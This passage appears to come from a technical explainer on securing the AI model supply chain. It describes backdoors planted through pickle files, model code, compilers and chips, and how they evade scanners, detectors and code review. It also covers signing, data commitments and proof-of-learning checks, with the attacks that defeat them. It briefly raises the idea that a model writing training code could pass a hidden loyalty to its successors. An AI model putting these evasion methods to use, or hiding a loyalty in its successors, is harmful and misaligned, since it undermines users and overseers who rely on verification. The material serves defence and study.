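Safetensors, a safer format that stores only the weights, has existed since 2022. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Scanners search these files for functions known to be dangerous, so an attacker can evade them by using a different function or calling a forbidden one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues wrote two malicious files that got past two leading scanners. PyTorch has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions, but 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they sampled contained a model it couldn't load. Some libraries turn off the restriction to keep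 their own models working.

PickleBall, the alternative from Kellas and colleagues, reads the source code of the library a model was made for, identifies the functions a genuine model of that type needs, and blocks the rest. In their tests, it stopped all 84 malicious files and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models. Scanners had already found 82 of the malicious files, and the other two were written to evade scanners, so none was designed to defeat PickleBall. An attacker might still do harm by calling permitted functions in an unexpected order or with unusual inputs, although the researchers know of no such attack.

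### Code that arrives with the model

Safetensors removes this risk from the weights file, but the computer still needs a definition of the network. The user's software library already contains one for common designs. Developers of newer designs often publish their own Python files alongside the weights, and users must allow the loader to run them.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face require this permission. It also cites a survey of five model hubs that found such code in more than 45,000 repositories. None of the hubs isolated the code from the rest of the user's machine, and only Hugging Face scanned it automatically. Many developers thought the permission only let the loader read a description of the model.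 *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how users rely on the default settings of hubs that trust contributors to publish safe code.

A hostile publisher could use the model code to add a backdoor without tampering with the weights. Ngo and colleagues ran their signature check as ordinary code beside an image classifier, and a publisher could put the same check in the model code. An inspector who studied only the weights would not find the backdoor.

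Li and colleagues tested a different attack, which steals private data. The victim downloads a model with clean weights but altered code, then fine-tunes it on confidential text on an offline machine. During fine-tuning, the code recognises secrets, such as phone numbers and access keys, and makes the model memorise them, so the fine-tuned weights contain the private data. After the victim puts the model online, the attacker retrieves the secrets by sending it particular questions.

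They planted secrets in the training data for three tasks and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights. The attack recovered between 98% and 100% of the secrets exactly, and the model's scores on its intended tasks fell by less than 3%. The code also left the extra training out of the reported error, so the victim's charts looked normal. Training took 13.8% longer. Four scanners flagged nothing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the code 20 times and described the suspicious parts as unusual engineering, without mentioning a backdoor or data theft.

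However, the preprint is unfinished. It claims similar success on three other models, but its tables have placeholders for those results. Its abstract also says that the attack gets around a privacy method that adds noise during training, but in its results the method reduced the attack's success to zero. Li and colleagues argue that this much noise would also stop a model from learning a new skill.

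The best time to catch hijacked code is before it runs. A user can refuse custom code and load the same weights with a trusted library's definition, if one exists. Otherwise, someone has to read the code. Li and colleagues concede that an experienced reviewer might notice the odd operations. The attack concentrates its changes in the later layers during training, so monitoring each layer separately might also expose it.

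### A compiler that adds the backdoor

Even if the weights and model code are clean, the compiler can add a backdoor when it prepares the model for a particular device. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler, to do this. The compiled model checks each input for a secret trigger and gives the attacker's answer if it finds one, or the original network's answer if it doesn't. In their tests, the trigger worked every time and accuracy on normal inputs didn't change.

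Inspecting the training data, the weights or the model code can't reveal this backdoor, because it doesn't exist until the compiler runs. Querying the compiled model rarely helps either, because test inputs are unlikely to contain the trigger, just as the bank's test applications miss Snoogle's. The image trigger contains 300 secret bits, far too many to guess. The text trigger has only about 22, so someone who knows its general form could use a computer to try all 4.8 million possibilities. The paper's term "blackbox-undetectable" therefore suits the image version much better.

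An inspector could also examine the compiled program. In one infected language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, in a program several times that size. The names of the added functions hinted at the backdoor, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove those names. Clifford and colleagues think that finding the backdoor this way is generally infeasible unless the inspector already knows the attack.

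Clifford and colleagues conclude that inspectors can reliably detect some backdoors, including this one, only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. If the attacker contributed malicious code to an open-source compiler, a careful reader could find it in the compiler's source. If the user installed a ready-made compiler, its published source might be clean even though the program is malicious. Someone who downloads a precompiled model may never see the compiler. They advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and any proprietary compiler they can't verify.

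A user who keeps the original model can also compile it with an unrelated compiler and compare the two versions' answers. The answers should match on normal inputs and differ when somebody uses the trigger. This roughly doubles the computation required and exposes the backdoor only once an attacker tries to use it.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 why reading a compiler's source code isn't enough. His lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes an attack with three steps:

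1. He changed a compiler so that it secretly gave him access whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. Anyone reading the compiler's source could still see this change.
2. He made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself.
3. He compiled this version and then deleted both changes from the source.

The source was now clean, but the working compiler still contained the attack and passed it on to every new version. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used the attack against another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. Thompson argued that no amount of reading source code protects people from software by someone they don't trust. He could have attacked another tool or a processor's microcode, and he expected tampering at lower levels to be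 harder to find.

Wheeler's paper develops a reply called diverse double-compiling, which Henry Spencer had proposed in 1998. Suppose *A* is the suspect compiler, *s* is its published source code, and *T* is an unrelated compiler. Write *c*(*s*, *X*) for the program that compiler *X* produces from *s*. The checker first confirms that *A* can reproduce itself, so that *c*(*s*, *A*) = *A*, and then computes

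*B* = *c*(*s*, *T*) and *C* = *c*(*s*, *B*).

*B* and *A* are different files because *T* generates machine code in its own way. But if *s* is the source of *A*, then *A* and *B* should behave the same way and produce identical files when they compile *s*, so *C* should match *A* bit for bit. A hidden addition to *A* would break the match, because *A* is not used to produce *B* or *C*.

*T* can have flaws, as long as it's free of an attack that would affect this test in the same way. The attacker would therefore need to have tampered with both compilers to evade the test. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler, using GCC, an unrelated compiler, as *T*.

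A match shows that the program corresponds to its source, but the source itself may be malicious. The method could expose ImpNet if someone had hidden it in a compiler program and left the source clean. If they had added it to the source, both versions would contain it and would still match.

### Can anyone double-compile a training run?

Like compilation, training turns data and code that people can read into a file they can't. An outsider could repeat a training run with different software on different machines and compare the weights. But two untampered runs rarely produce identical weights, even with the same data and random seeds, because different machines can round the arithmetic differently.

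Compilers produce different files too, but *B* and *A* behave identically, so the second compilation removes the differences. Two training runs usually produce models that behave slightly differently, and an ordinary model doesn't generate its own weights, so training has no second step that would remove the differences.

The outsider could instead accept weights that nearly match. Wheeler warns that when an attacker may be involved, it is extremely difficult to show that the differences between two files are harmless. The white-box proofs confirm this for some networks. If an outsider repeated Snoogle's training with fresh random numbers, no efficient comparison would reveal the cosine backdoor, so a rule loose enough to accept every honest run would also accept the backdoored weights.

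Wheeler's method therefore has no direct counterpart for a whole training run, but outsiders can still use it to check the compilers that built the training software. They can also recompile a finished model and compare the files exactly, if the compiler is deterministic and the publisher discloses the compiler's version and settings. A later section covers how much of the training they can repeat.

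Thompson's attack applies more closely to training than Wheeler's defence does. A model that writes training code or data for its successors could try to pass on a hidden loyalty, even if people found nothing wrong with the code they reviewed. Giving some of the work to an unrelated model would make this harder, but no one would know exactly what the resulting weights should be.

### A chip that changes the answer

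Phones, cars and other devices often run neural networks on custom chips to save power, and the company that trains the network may not make the chip. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The chip manufacturer alters at most three neurons so that they respond unusually strongly to a trigger, such as a small square in an image. It also adds two tiny circuits to the chip, one to detect that response and another to change the model's answer.

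The weights are therefore not completely clean, but they don't produce wrong answers by themselves. Without the altered chip, the models assigned at most 0.6% of triggered images to the attacker's class. On the altered chip, they assigned 100% when the attack used one neuron and between 93% and 100% when it used three. Accuracy on normal images fell by up to 2.8 percentage points.

Neural Cleanse and a second detector, MNTD, found no backdoor in any of the models. Both check the model for signs of a backdoor, but the step that causes the wrong answer is in the chip. After retraining, the attack still worked at least 89% of the time, even when the defender had examples of the trigger.

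An owner with the original weights could find the altered neurons by comparing files before the model goes onto the chip. Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to read the weights back once the model is on the chip. The owner could still run the original model on another machine and compare its answers with the chip's, but would notice a difference only after the trigger appeared. The circuits can also stay off until the device has processed a set number of inputs, which could keep the backdoor inactive throughout testing.

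The evidence that nobody can find the circuits is weaker. Amgain and colleagues used chip-design software to estimate that the circuits add at most 0.1% to the chip's area, and up to 3.4% to its power use in one design. They argue that normal manufacturing variation would hide the differences, but they didn't run any hardware tests. Their study covers only image classifiers on custom chips. It excludes general-purpose processors, including the graphics processors that run most large language models.

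In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, says he expects the method to extend to language models on custom chips. He suggests checking finished chips for added circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

### What a verification claim has to cover

Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. What a neural network's trusted computing base includes depends on the claim.

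| Claim | What it has to cover |
|---|---|
| The published model has no backdoor | The weights, and the model code that defines what they compute |
| The product behaves like the model that inspectors tested | Everything above, plus the loader, libraries, compiler, operating system and chip |
| A stated training run produced these weights | The data, training code and random numbers, plus the libraries, compilers and machines that ran the training |

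Even the narrowest claim has to cover the model code as well as the weights, because the same weights can behave differently under different code. The wider claims also have to cover how the tools were built, since Thompson's compiler was malicious even though its source code was clean.

No verifier can trace every tool back to its origin, so any real claim depends partly on trust. A verifier can take less on trust by using Safetensors files and standard model code, and by compiling the model with tools that other people have independently rebuilt. The verifier can then state the exact version of each component they checked and list the ones they took on trust. If the bank buys a finished device from Snoogle, the chip and the compiler belong on that list unless someone independent has checked them.

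## Signed models and records of origin

A list of checked components helps users only if the files on their machines are the ones somebody checked. Publishers can let users verify this with digital signatures. Only the holder of a publisher's key can produce a release that passes the signature check, just as only the holder of Snoogle's signing key could produce a trigger.

### Signing and checking a model

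The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signed models in 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how to use it with Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services. The process has five steps:

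1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same hash.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file with its hash.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity for just long enough to sign one model.
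4. The software signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log.
5. The user downloads the model and its signature file, recomputes every hash, and checks the signature, the log entry and the signer's identity.

If anyone changes a single bit of the weights after signing, the hash no longer matches. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. Publishers who don't want to use Sigstore can sign with their own long-lived key.

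The identity check requires the user to know who should have signed. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives users of its Granite models the exact email address to look for. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT under its misspelled version of EleutherAI's name. The signature would have been valid, and only a user who compared the names would have noticed the misspelling.

The manifest also has to include everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's message before it reaches the model. Many deployments sign only the weights or the packaged program, so an attacker can change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack.

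According to Sigstore, the public log helps stop a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name. This works only if someone at the company watches the log for unexpected entries. The log also makes it riskier to send one customer a special version. A publisher could still sign two versions, but both signatures would be on public record. Google's (2025) claim that the log ensures every user gets the same model is therefore a little too strong.

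### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it publishes on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's model hub Kaggle that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity.

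Most publishers on open hubs have had no such push to sign. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million changes made to Hugging Face repositories in 2023. About 1,240 had signatures, and Hugging Face marked only 296 as valid. On Maven Central, a registry for Java software that requires signatures, publishers signed 97.1% of files. The study found no evidence that news of major attacks led more people to sign. These figures predate the OpenSSF format, but they suggest that adoption will depend mostly on whether hubs make signing compulsory.

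A signature also has no effect until somebody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up this check themselves for the models their servers download.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled the signing key or account signed a manifest containing the hashes of these exact files. It doesn't show how the publisher made the files or what the model does. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a saved hash can't show that a file was ever the right one. A signature also identifies who vouched for the file, but that person may be wrong or dishonest.

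If an intruder replaces a signed model on a hub, the replacement will fail the signature check unless the intruder can also sign as the publisher. The check would have protected users if the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had swapped a model's files on its servers. But the agents also found users' credentials. If a hub signs uploads automatically, as in the Kaggle prototype, someone with a stolen account could upload a poisoned model and get a valid signature for it. Publishers can avoid this by signing models before uploading them, with a key or login that the hub doesn't hold.

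Signing doesn't protect against an insider who tampers with the model before the publisher signs it. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature would still be valid if someone had added a backdoor at any earlier stage. Google recommends signing during training and checking the model at every later step, which would detect a model replaced between the training cluster and the release. But Google explicitly assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. An engineer with write access, an intruder in the cluster and a contributor of poisoned data can all act before the first signature.

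A signature doesn't protect against a backdoor inserted by the publisher. Snoogle could sign a backdoored loan classifier, and the bank could verify only that the file was the one Snoogle had signed. The signature would still be useful in a later dispute. If the bank discovered a trigger, Snoogle couldn't plausibly claim that someone else had altered the file after release, though it could blame a stolen key or one of its own employees.

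### Copies the signature doesn't cover

Many people who run language models at home use a quantized copy that someone else made. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. This changes every weight file, so the developer's signature no longer matches the files.

The converter could sign the new file, but a dishonest converter could also sign a backdoored copy. The user needs evidence that the copy came from the signed original, and the most direct way to get it is to repeat the conversion and produce the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it exactly. The format has no field for the compiler and settings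 used to build the conversion program, and changing either can cause small rounding differences that alter the stored weights.

Some of the files can be reproduced despite the missing records. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories that disclosed the other inputs. They could not reproduce any of the four-bit files they targeted by following the published description alone. After they supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each weight matrix, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on standard PC processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.06%.

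An approximate match is much less reassuring than an exact one. Liu and Tsai tried to distinguish harmless rounding differences from tampering with a statistical test, but it missed a targeted edit to the weights that represent individual tokens. Even an exact match shows only that the model wasn't tampered with during conversion, because a faithful copy can carry over a backdoor from the original.

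### Committing to a dataset

The hashes in a model's manifest don't show what data the developer used. The developer can record that separately with a Merkle tree, which reduces a dataset to a single hash called the root.

Suppose the bank has four past applications, *r*₁ to *r*₄, each with the correct decision. Write *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings. The bank computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ) for each application,

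*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄),

root = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄).

The bank then signs the root or publishes it in a log. If someone changes the decision on the third application from "no" to "yes", *h*₃ changes, which changes *h*₃₄ and then the root. To prove that the third application was in the dataset, the bank reveals *r*₃, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂, and anyone can recompute the root without seeing the other three applications. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. For the 9.7 billion documents that remained after Olmo 3's filtering, it would need about 34 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte.

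Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested data poisoning on a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were rare, so those 48 recordings were about a quarter of the truck examples used in training. As a defence, Dahme proposes a hash tree with a signed root. Each leaf hashes a recording's identifier, label and files, and the training program stops if the data's root doesn't match the signed root.

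This catches changes made after the commitment. It would also have helped the Apertus team, whose launch scripts silently left out part of the text mixture, if someone had first committed to the intended files. But if a dishonest annotator mislabels the trucks before the commitment, the root commits the developer to the wrong labels.

A developer that keeps its data private can still publish the root and open the dataset to an investigator later. Publishing the root prevents the developer from substituting a cleaner dataset after a problem emerges. But a small proof that one document was included doesn't rule out poison in the others, so the investigator needs the full data. The root also doesn't prove that the developer trained on this dataset. Proving that requires the checks in the next section.

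### Build records and bills of materials

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard framework for recording how developers built a program. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes a SLSA record as identifying the system that built the program and listing the instructions, parameters, environment variables and hashes of the other software used in the build. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the format that holds the record. A statement in this format identifies one or more files by their hashes and contains a claim, labelled by type.

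For a trained model, the file would be the final checkpoint. The claim could include the hash of the base model, the Merkle root of the data, the version of the training code, the settings and the random seeds. If the account by Tian's former colleagues is right, records like these could have shortened the search at ByteDance, as long as they included a hash of the installed PyTorch library and not just its version number.

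The value of the record depends on who writes it. An engineer who plants a backdoor and also fills in the record can leave the backdoor out. SLSA guidance therefore emphasises automated build services that resist tampering. Business Today's *AI's Weakest Link* argues that these frameworks move trust from the model to whoever makes the record, and that a backdoored checkpoint can have a complete chain of valid records. The objection is fair if the same people control the training and the record. If a separate team runs the recording service, a saboteur has to compromise both the training and the service, or make a change that the service doesn't record.

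A bill of materials is a broader list of a product's ingredients. For a model, it might name the base model, datasets, licences and known limitations in a form that software can read. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automated tool to generate one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but this overstates how much publishers disclosed, because 20 of those points come from basic fields, such as the document's own serial number, that were always present. The part about the model itself, including its data and limitations, was only about 20% complete, and 39% of the documents named a training dataset.

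Coverage across the whole hub is lower. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models declared their training datasets in the standard field, and 29.6% named a base model. An inspector who wants to compare a fine-tuned model with its base therefore often has to work out which base to use. The completeness score measures only whether fields are filled in, so a hostile publisher could score 100 with false entries.

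### A backdoor as proof of authorship

Someone who copies a model can easily delete its signature file and claim to have trained the model, so some researchers have proposed putting the evidence of authorship in the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* shows how the vector *z* that Snoogle hid in the first layer could serve as this evidence.

The trainer plants *z* as before and keeps it secret. To prove authorship, the trainer reveals *z*, and the verifier runs the network on *z* and on the all-zero input. The verifier accepts if the outputs are almost identical. The real trainer always passes. Under the lattice assumption, anyone else has only a negligible chance of finding a vector that passes, even with all the weights.

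Once the trainer reveals *z*, however, anyone can present it as their own proof, or use the backdoor by adding *z* to any input to create a collision. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the verifier that the trainer knows such a vector without revealing it. They expect this to be practical because the check is simple, but they haven't built it.

The proof shows that someone knows the secret, but linking that person to a company takes separate evidence, such as a dated and signed commitment to *z*. The proof works only for networks with the fixed, compressing first layer described earlier. A customer who accepts it also learns that the trainer tampered with the random numbers and can produce collisions that nobody else can, so an honest trainer who marks a model this way has the same power as a hostile one.

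### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against manipulation of training data and pre-trained components, though this requirement doesn't apply yet. It is part of a wider duty to resist "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that doesn't describe a provider that plants a backdoor in its own system.

The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure behind them. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers where the training data came from. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, so the exemption covers many of the models people download from hubs.

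The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the cybersecurity duty in more detail. Its security commitments mainly cover theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, but also include protection against insiders. Neither the Act nor the code requires developers to sign their weights.

US federal guidance is more specific about the technique but isn't binding. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the National Security Agency and its partners recommend using signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of each part of an AI system. Their 2025 guidance, *AI Data Security*, extends this to training data and recommends signing the original dataset and every later revision.

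California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, addresses tampering before a model's release. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law leaves the choice of controls to the developer. It may not cover an executive who orders a secret loyalty trained into a model, because the executive may have the authority to approve changes to the weights.

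## Checking a training run by re-running or proving its steps

To show that it trained a model on the data it committed to, a developer can keep a record that lets someone else repeat parts of the run, or produce a cryptographic proof that it carried out the training steps correctly.

### Repeating steps from a transcript

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out how to check a run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. This record is the training transcript. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result *Ŵ* with the weights *W* that the developer saved. The segment passes if

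‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance for rounding differences between machines.

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over ownership. Someone who steals a finished model has no transcript of its training, and Jia and colleagues argued that forging one would take at least as much computation as training the model. They also considered an owner who distributes training across machines it doesn't trust, which is closer to the bank's position.

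Repeating the whole run would double its cost, so the verifier checks a sample. Suppose a run has *N* = 100,000 steps and a saboteur altered *k* = 100 of them. Each randomly chosen step is clean with probability 1 − *k*/*N* = 0.999, so checking *s* steps catches the saboteur with probability of about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*s*.

With *s* = 1,000, the chance of catching the tampering is 63%. With *s* = 4,600, it is 99%, and the checks take less than 5% of the compute used for the run. But if the saboteur altered only one step, checking 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of catching it, and a 99% chance would require checking 99,000 different steps.

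A saboteur can insert a backdoor in a single training step by overwriting some of the weights. A large change would show up as an unusual jump between checkpoints, but a backdoor that needs only a small change might not.

The formula also assumes that the verifier can check single steps, which requires the weights from just before each one. Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps. The transcript then has 100 segments, and a saboteur could put all 100 altered steps into one of them. Repeating one random segment takes as much compute as checking 1,000 random single steps, but it catches this saboteur only 1% of the time instead of 63%. Saving the weights at every step would avoid the problem, but for Olmo 3 that would take the 42 petabytes calculated earlier.

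In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) suggest a compromise for future work but haven't tested it. The verifier picks a segment of the training run, the developer re-runs it and saves checkpoints much closer together, and the verifier then checks a few of the short intervals between those checkpoints.

The developer must also commit to the whole transcript before learning which steps the verifier will check. In the original scheme, the choice was predictable. To save work, the verifier checked only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, since forged steps would probably be large. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) exploited this with a transcript whose largest changes were genuine, so the verifier checked only those and missed the forged steps.

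### Room to hide in the rounding

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down to 100,000,000. Subtracting first, then adding 1, gives 1. Different graphics processors split long sums differently, and each training step starts from the previous step's slightly different result.

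Jia and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with the same starting weights and batches. A single repeated step was off by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. After the whole run, the two copies were about 96% as far apart as independently trained models. Software settings meant to remove the randomness reduced this to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

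A verifier must therefore tolerate some error at every step, and a hostile trainer can exploit this. Ordinary rounding errors point in all directions and partly cancel out, but a trainer can push every error the same way. If the verifier allowed an error of 0.1% of the distance between independent models at each step, 1,000 pushes could in principle cover the whole distance, as long as normal training didn't pull the weights back. The sampling formula doesn't help, because every altered step would pass the check.

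*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described the first attacks on the scheme, five months after its publication. In one, a thief invents a series of checkpoints that lie very close together, then adjusts the training examples until repeating a segment barely moves the weights, so the invented checkpoints fall within the tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that this worked only if the thief could choose a long gap between checkpoints and therefore a loose tolerance, which the verifier should set. Their own attacks worked under every setting of the scheme and needed much less computation. They also proposed scaling the tolerance to the size of each weight change, which limits errors in direction too. This stopped all the attacks known at the time, but they concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how deep networks train.

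These attackers are thieves who want to avoid the cost of training. A hostile trainer has already trained the model and wants to hide what went into it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to do this by replacing some examples in the transcript with others that produce almost the same weight changes. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if the replacements pass, a verifier would have equally good evidence that the model was trained on an example and that it wasn't. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists resistance to forgery as unsolved.

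The most direct solution is to remove the rounding differences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each intermediate result. Two machines that differ only in the last digits then usually round to the same number. They can still disagree when a value lies near the midpoint between two rounded values, so the trainer records which way it rounded in these cases and the auditor rounds the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA processor, in both full training and fine-tuning.

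If a training run can be repeated exactly, an auditor doesn't have to allow for any difference between the original and the repeat. If the trainer and the auditor both publish a hash of the weights after every step, a judge can find the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. For 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 comparisons, and the judge then has to repeat only one step. But the auditor still has to repeat the whole run. The largest model that Srivastava and colleagues tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, about 270 times smaller than Olmo 3.

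### Tying the transcript to the data

Choi and colleagues started from the case that matters for backdoors, in which a trainer uses one dataset and claims to have used another. Their verifier receives the full transcript, including the data and code, and looks for signs that each checkpoint resulted from the data listed for it.

One test relies on short-term memory. Just after a language model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the advantage then fades. For a passage *d* and weights *W*, they measure

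*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on held-out text − error on *d*.

This should rise sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the passages, without retraining anything. This check and a test of the data order together add about 1.3% to the compute used by the original run.

In experiments on a small GPT-2, the test detected a transcript joined from two different runs, because the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. It also detected checkpoints that Choi and colleagues had fabricated by averaging, and training that skipped even a small share of the data listed for a segment.

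The memory test can't find data that the trainer left out of the transcript, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of GitHub code to one segment, the test didn't detect it. But the weights had moved further than usual in that segment, and re-running the segment confirmed that it didn't match the transcript. They acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection, and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. An attack that needs only 250 poisoned documents, as in the experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite, would easily escape detection.

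A trainer who also controls the declared data can get past all these checks more simply, by openly listing the poisoned documents among billions of others. Every step then reproduces exactly, because the transcript accurately records the training.

### Checking while training is still going on

A verifier who waits for the finished transcript may discover tampering months after it happened. In an earlier paper, *PoTS* ("proof-of-training-steps"), members of the group that studied community training propose checking each step before the next one begins (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025). The auditor might be the trainer's own supervisor.

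The trainer performs one training step and reports the new weights and the batch. The auditor starts from the same earlier weights, freezes most of the network, and recomputes the update only for the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The step fails the check if the auditor's version of that layer differs from the trainer's by more than a threshold, which is based on the variation between repeated honest runs. Recomputing one layer was up to three times as fast as a full training step.

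Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, while the trainer lied about the batch. When 10% of the examples were poisoned to make the model refuse ordinary requests, the trigger worked between 16% and 56% of the time. The check on the last layer registered this level of poisoning in three of the models. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, it showed a clear change only when half the batch was poisoned, even though 10% poisoning worked best in that model. Recomputing a few more layers mostly fixed this. Trainers who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps were even easier to catch, because the extra steps moved the weights much further.

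With this shortcut, the auditor never recomputes the early layers, so a trainer could follow the recipe in the last layers and edit the early ones by hand. The experiments covered poisoned batches and hidden steps, but not this attack. A verifier could close this gap by recomputing every layer, but that would eliminate the shortcut's savings.

The method also requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer, and it became less reliable when the auditor checked several steps at once. Seddik and colleagues haven't tested it on pretraining or on larger models. But in principle it suits reinforcement learning better than the method of Choi and colleagues, which requires all the data to be known before training begins.

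### Proving the steps instead of repeating them

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer commits to the data and the weights. Software then translates every calculation in a training step into equations and produces a short proof that the committed numbers satisfy them, without revealing the numbers. If the proof covers every step, the developer can't hide tampering in an unsampled one. The check also needs no tolerance for rounding differences, because the equations specify how to round each number.

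Proving a training run takes far more computation than the training itself. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it runs for a long time, uses random numbers, and has steps that each depend on the one before. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) list the computing resources used by earlier systems and by their own.

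| System | Model | Weights | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT, 2023 | Logistic regression | 1,000 | A training run | 10 minutes, after an hour to commit |
| Confidential-DPproof, 2024 | Logistic regression | 41,000 | A training run with privacy protection | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | One training step | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | One training step | 15 minutes |
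| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One evaluation of the finished model | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Language model | 13 billion | One evaluation of the finished model | 131 seconds |

Of the systems in the table that prove training steps, Kaizen handles the largest model. At its speed on that model, proving Olmo 3's 650,000 steps one after another would take about 18 years. This assumes that a step of Olmo 3 is no harder to prove, even though Olmo 3 is 3,000 times larger. Checking a Kaizen proof, by contrast, takes 0.13 seconds.

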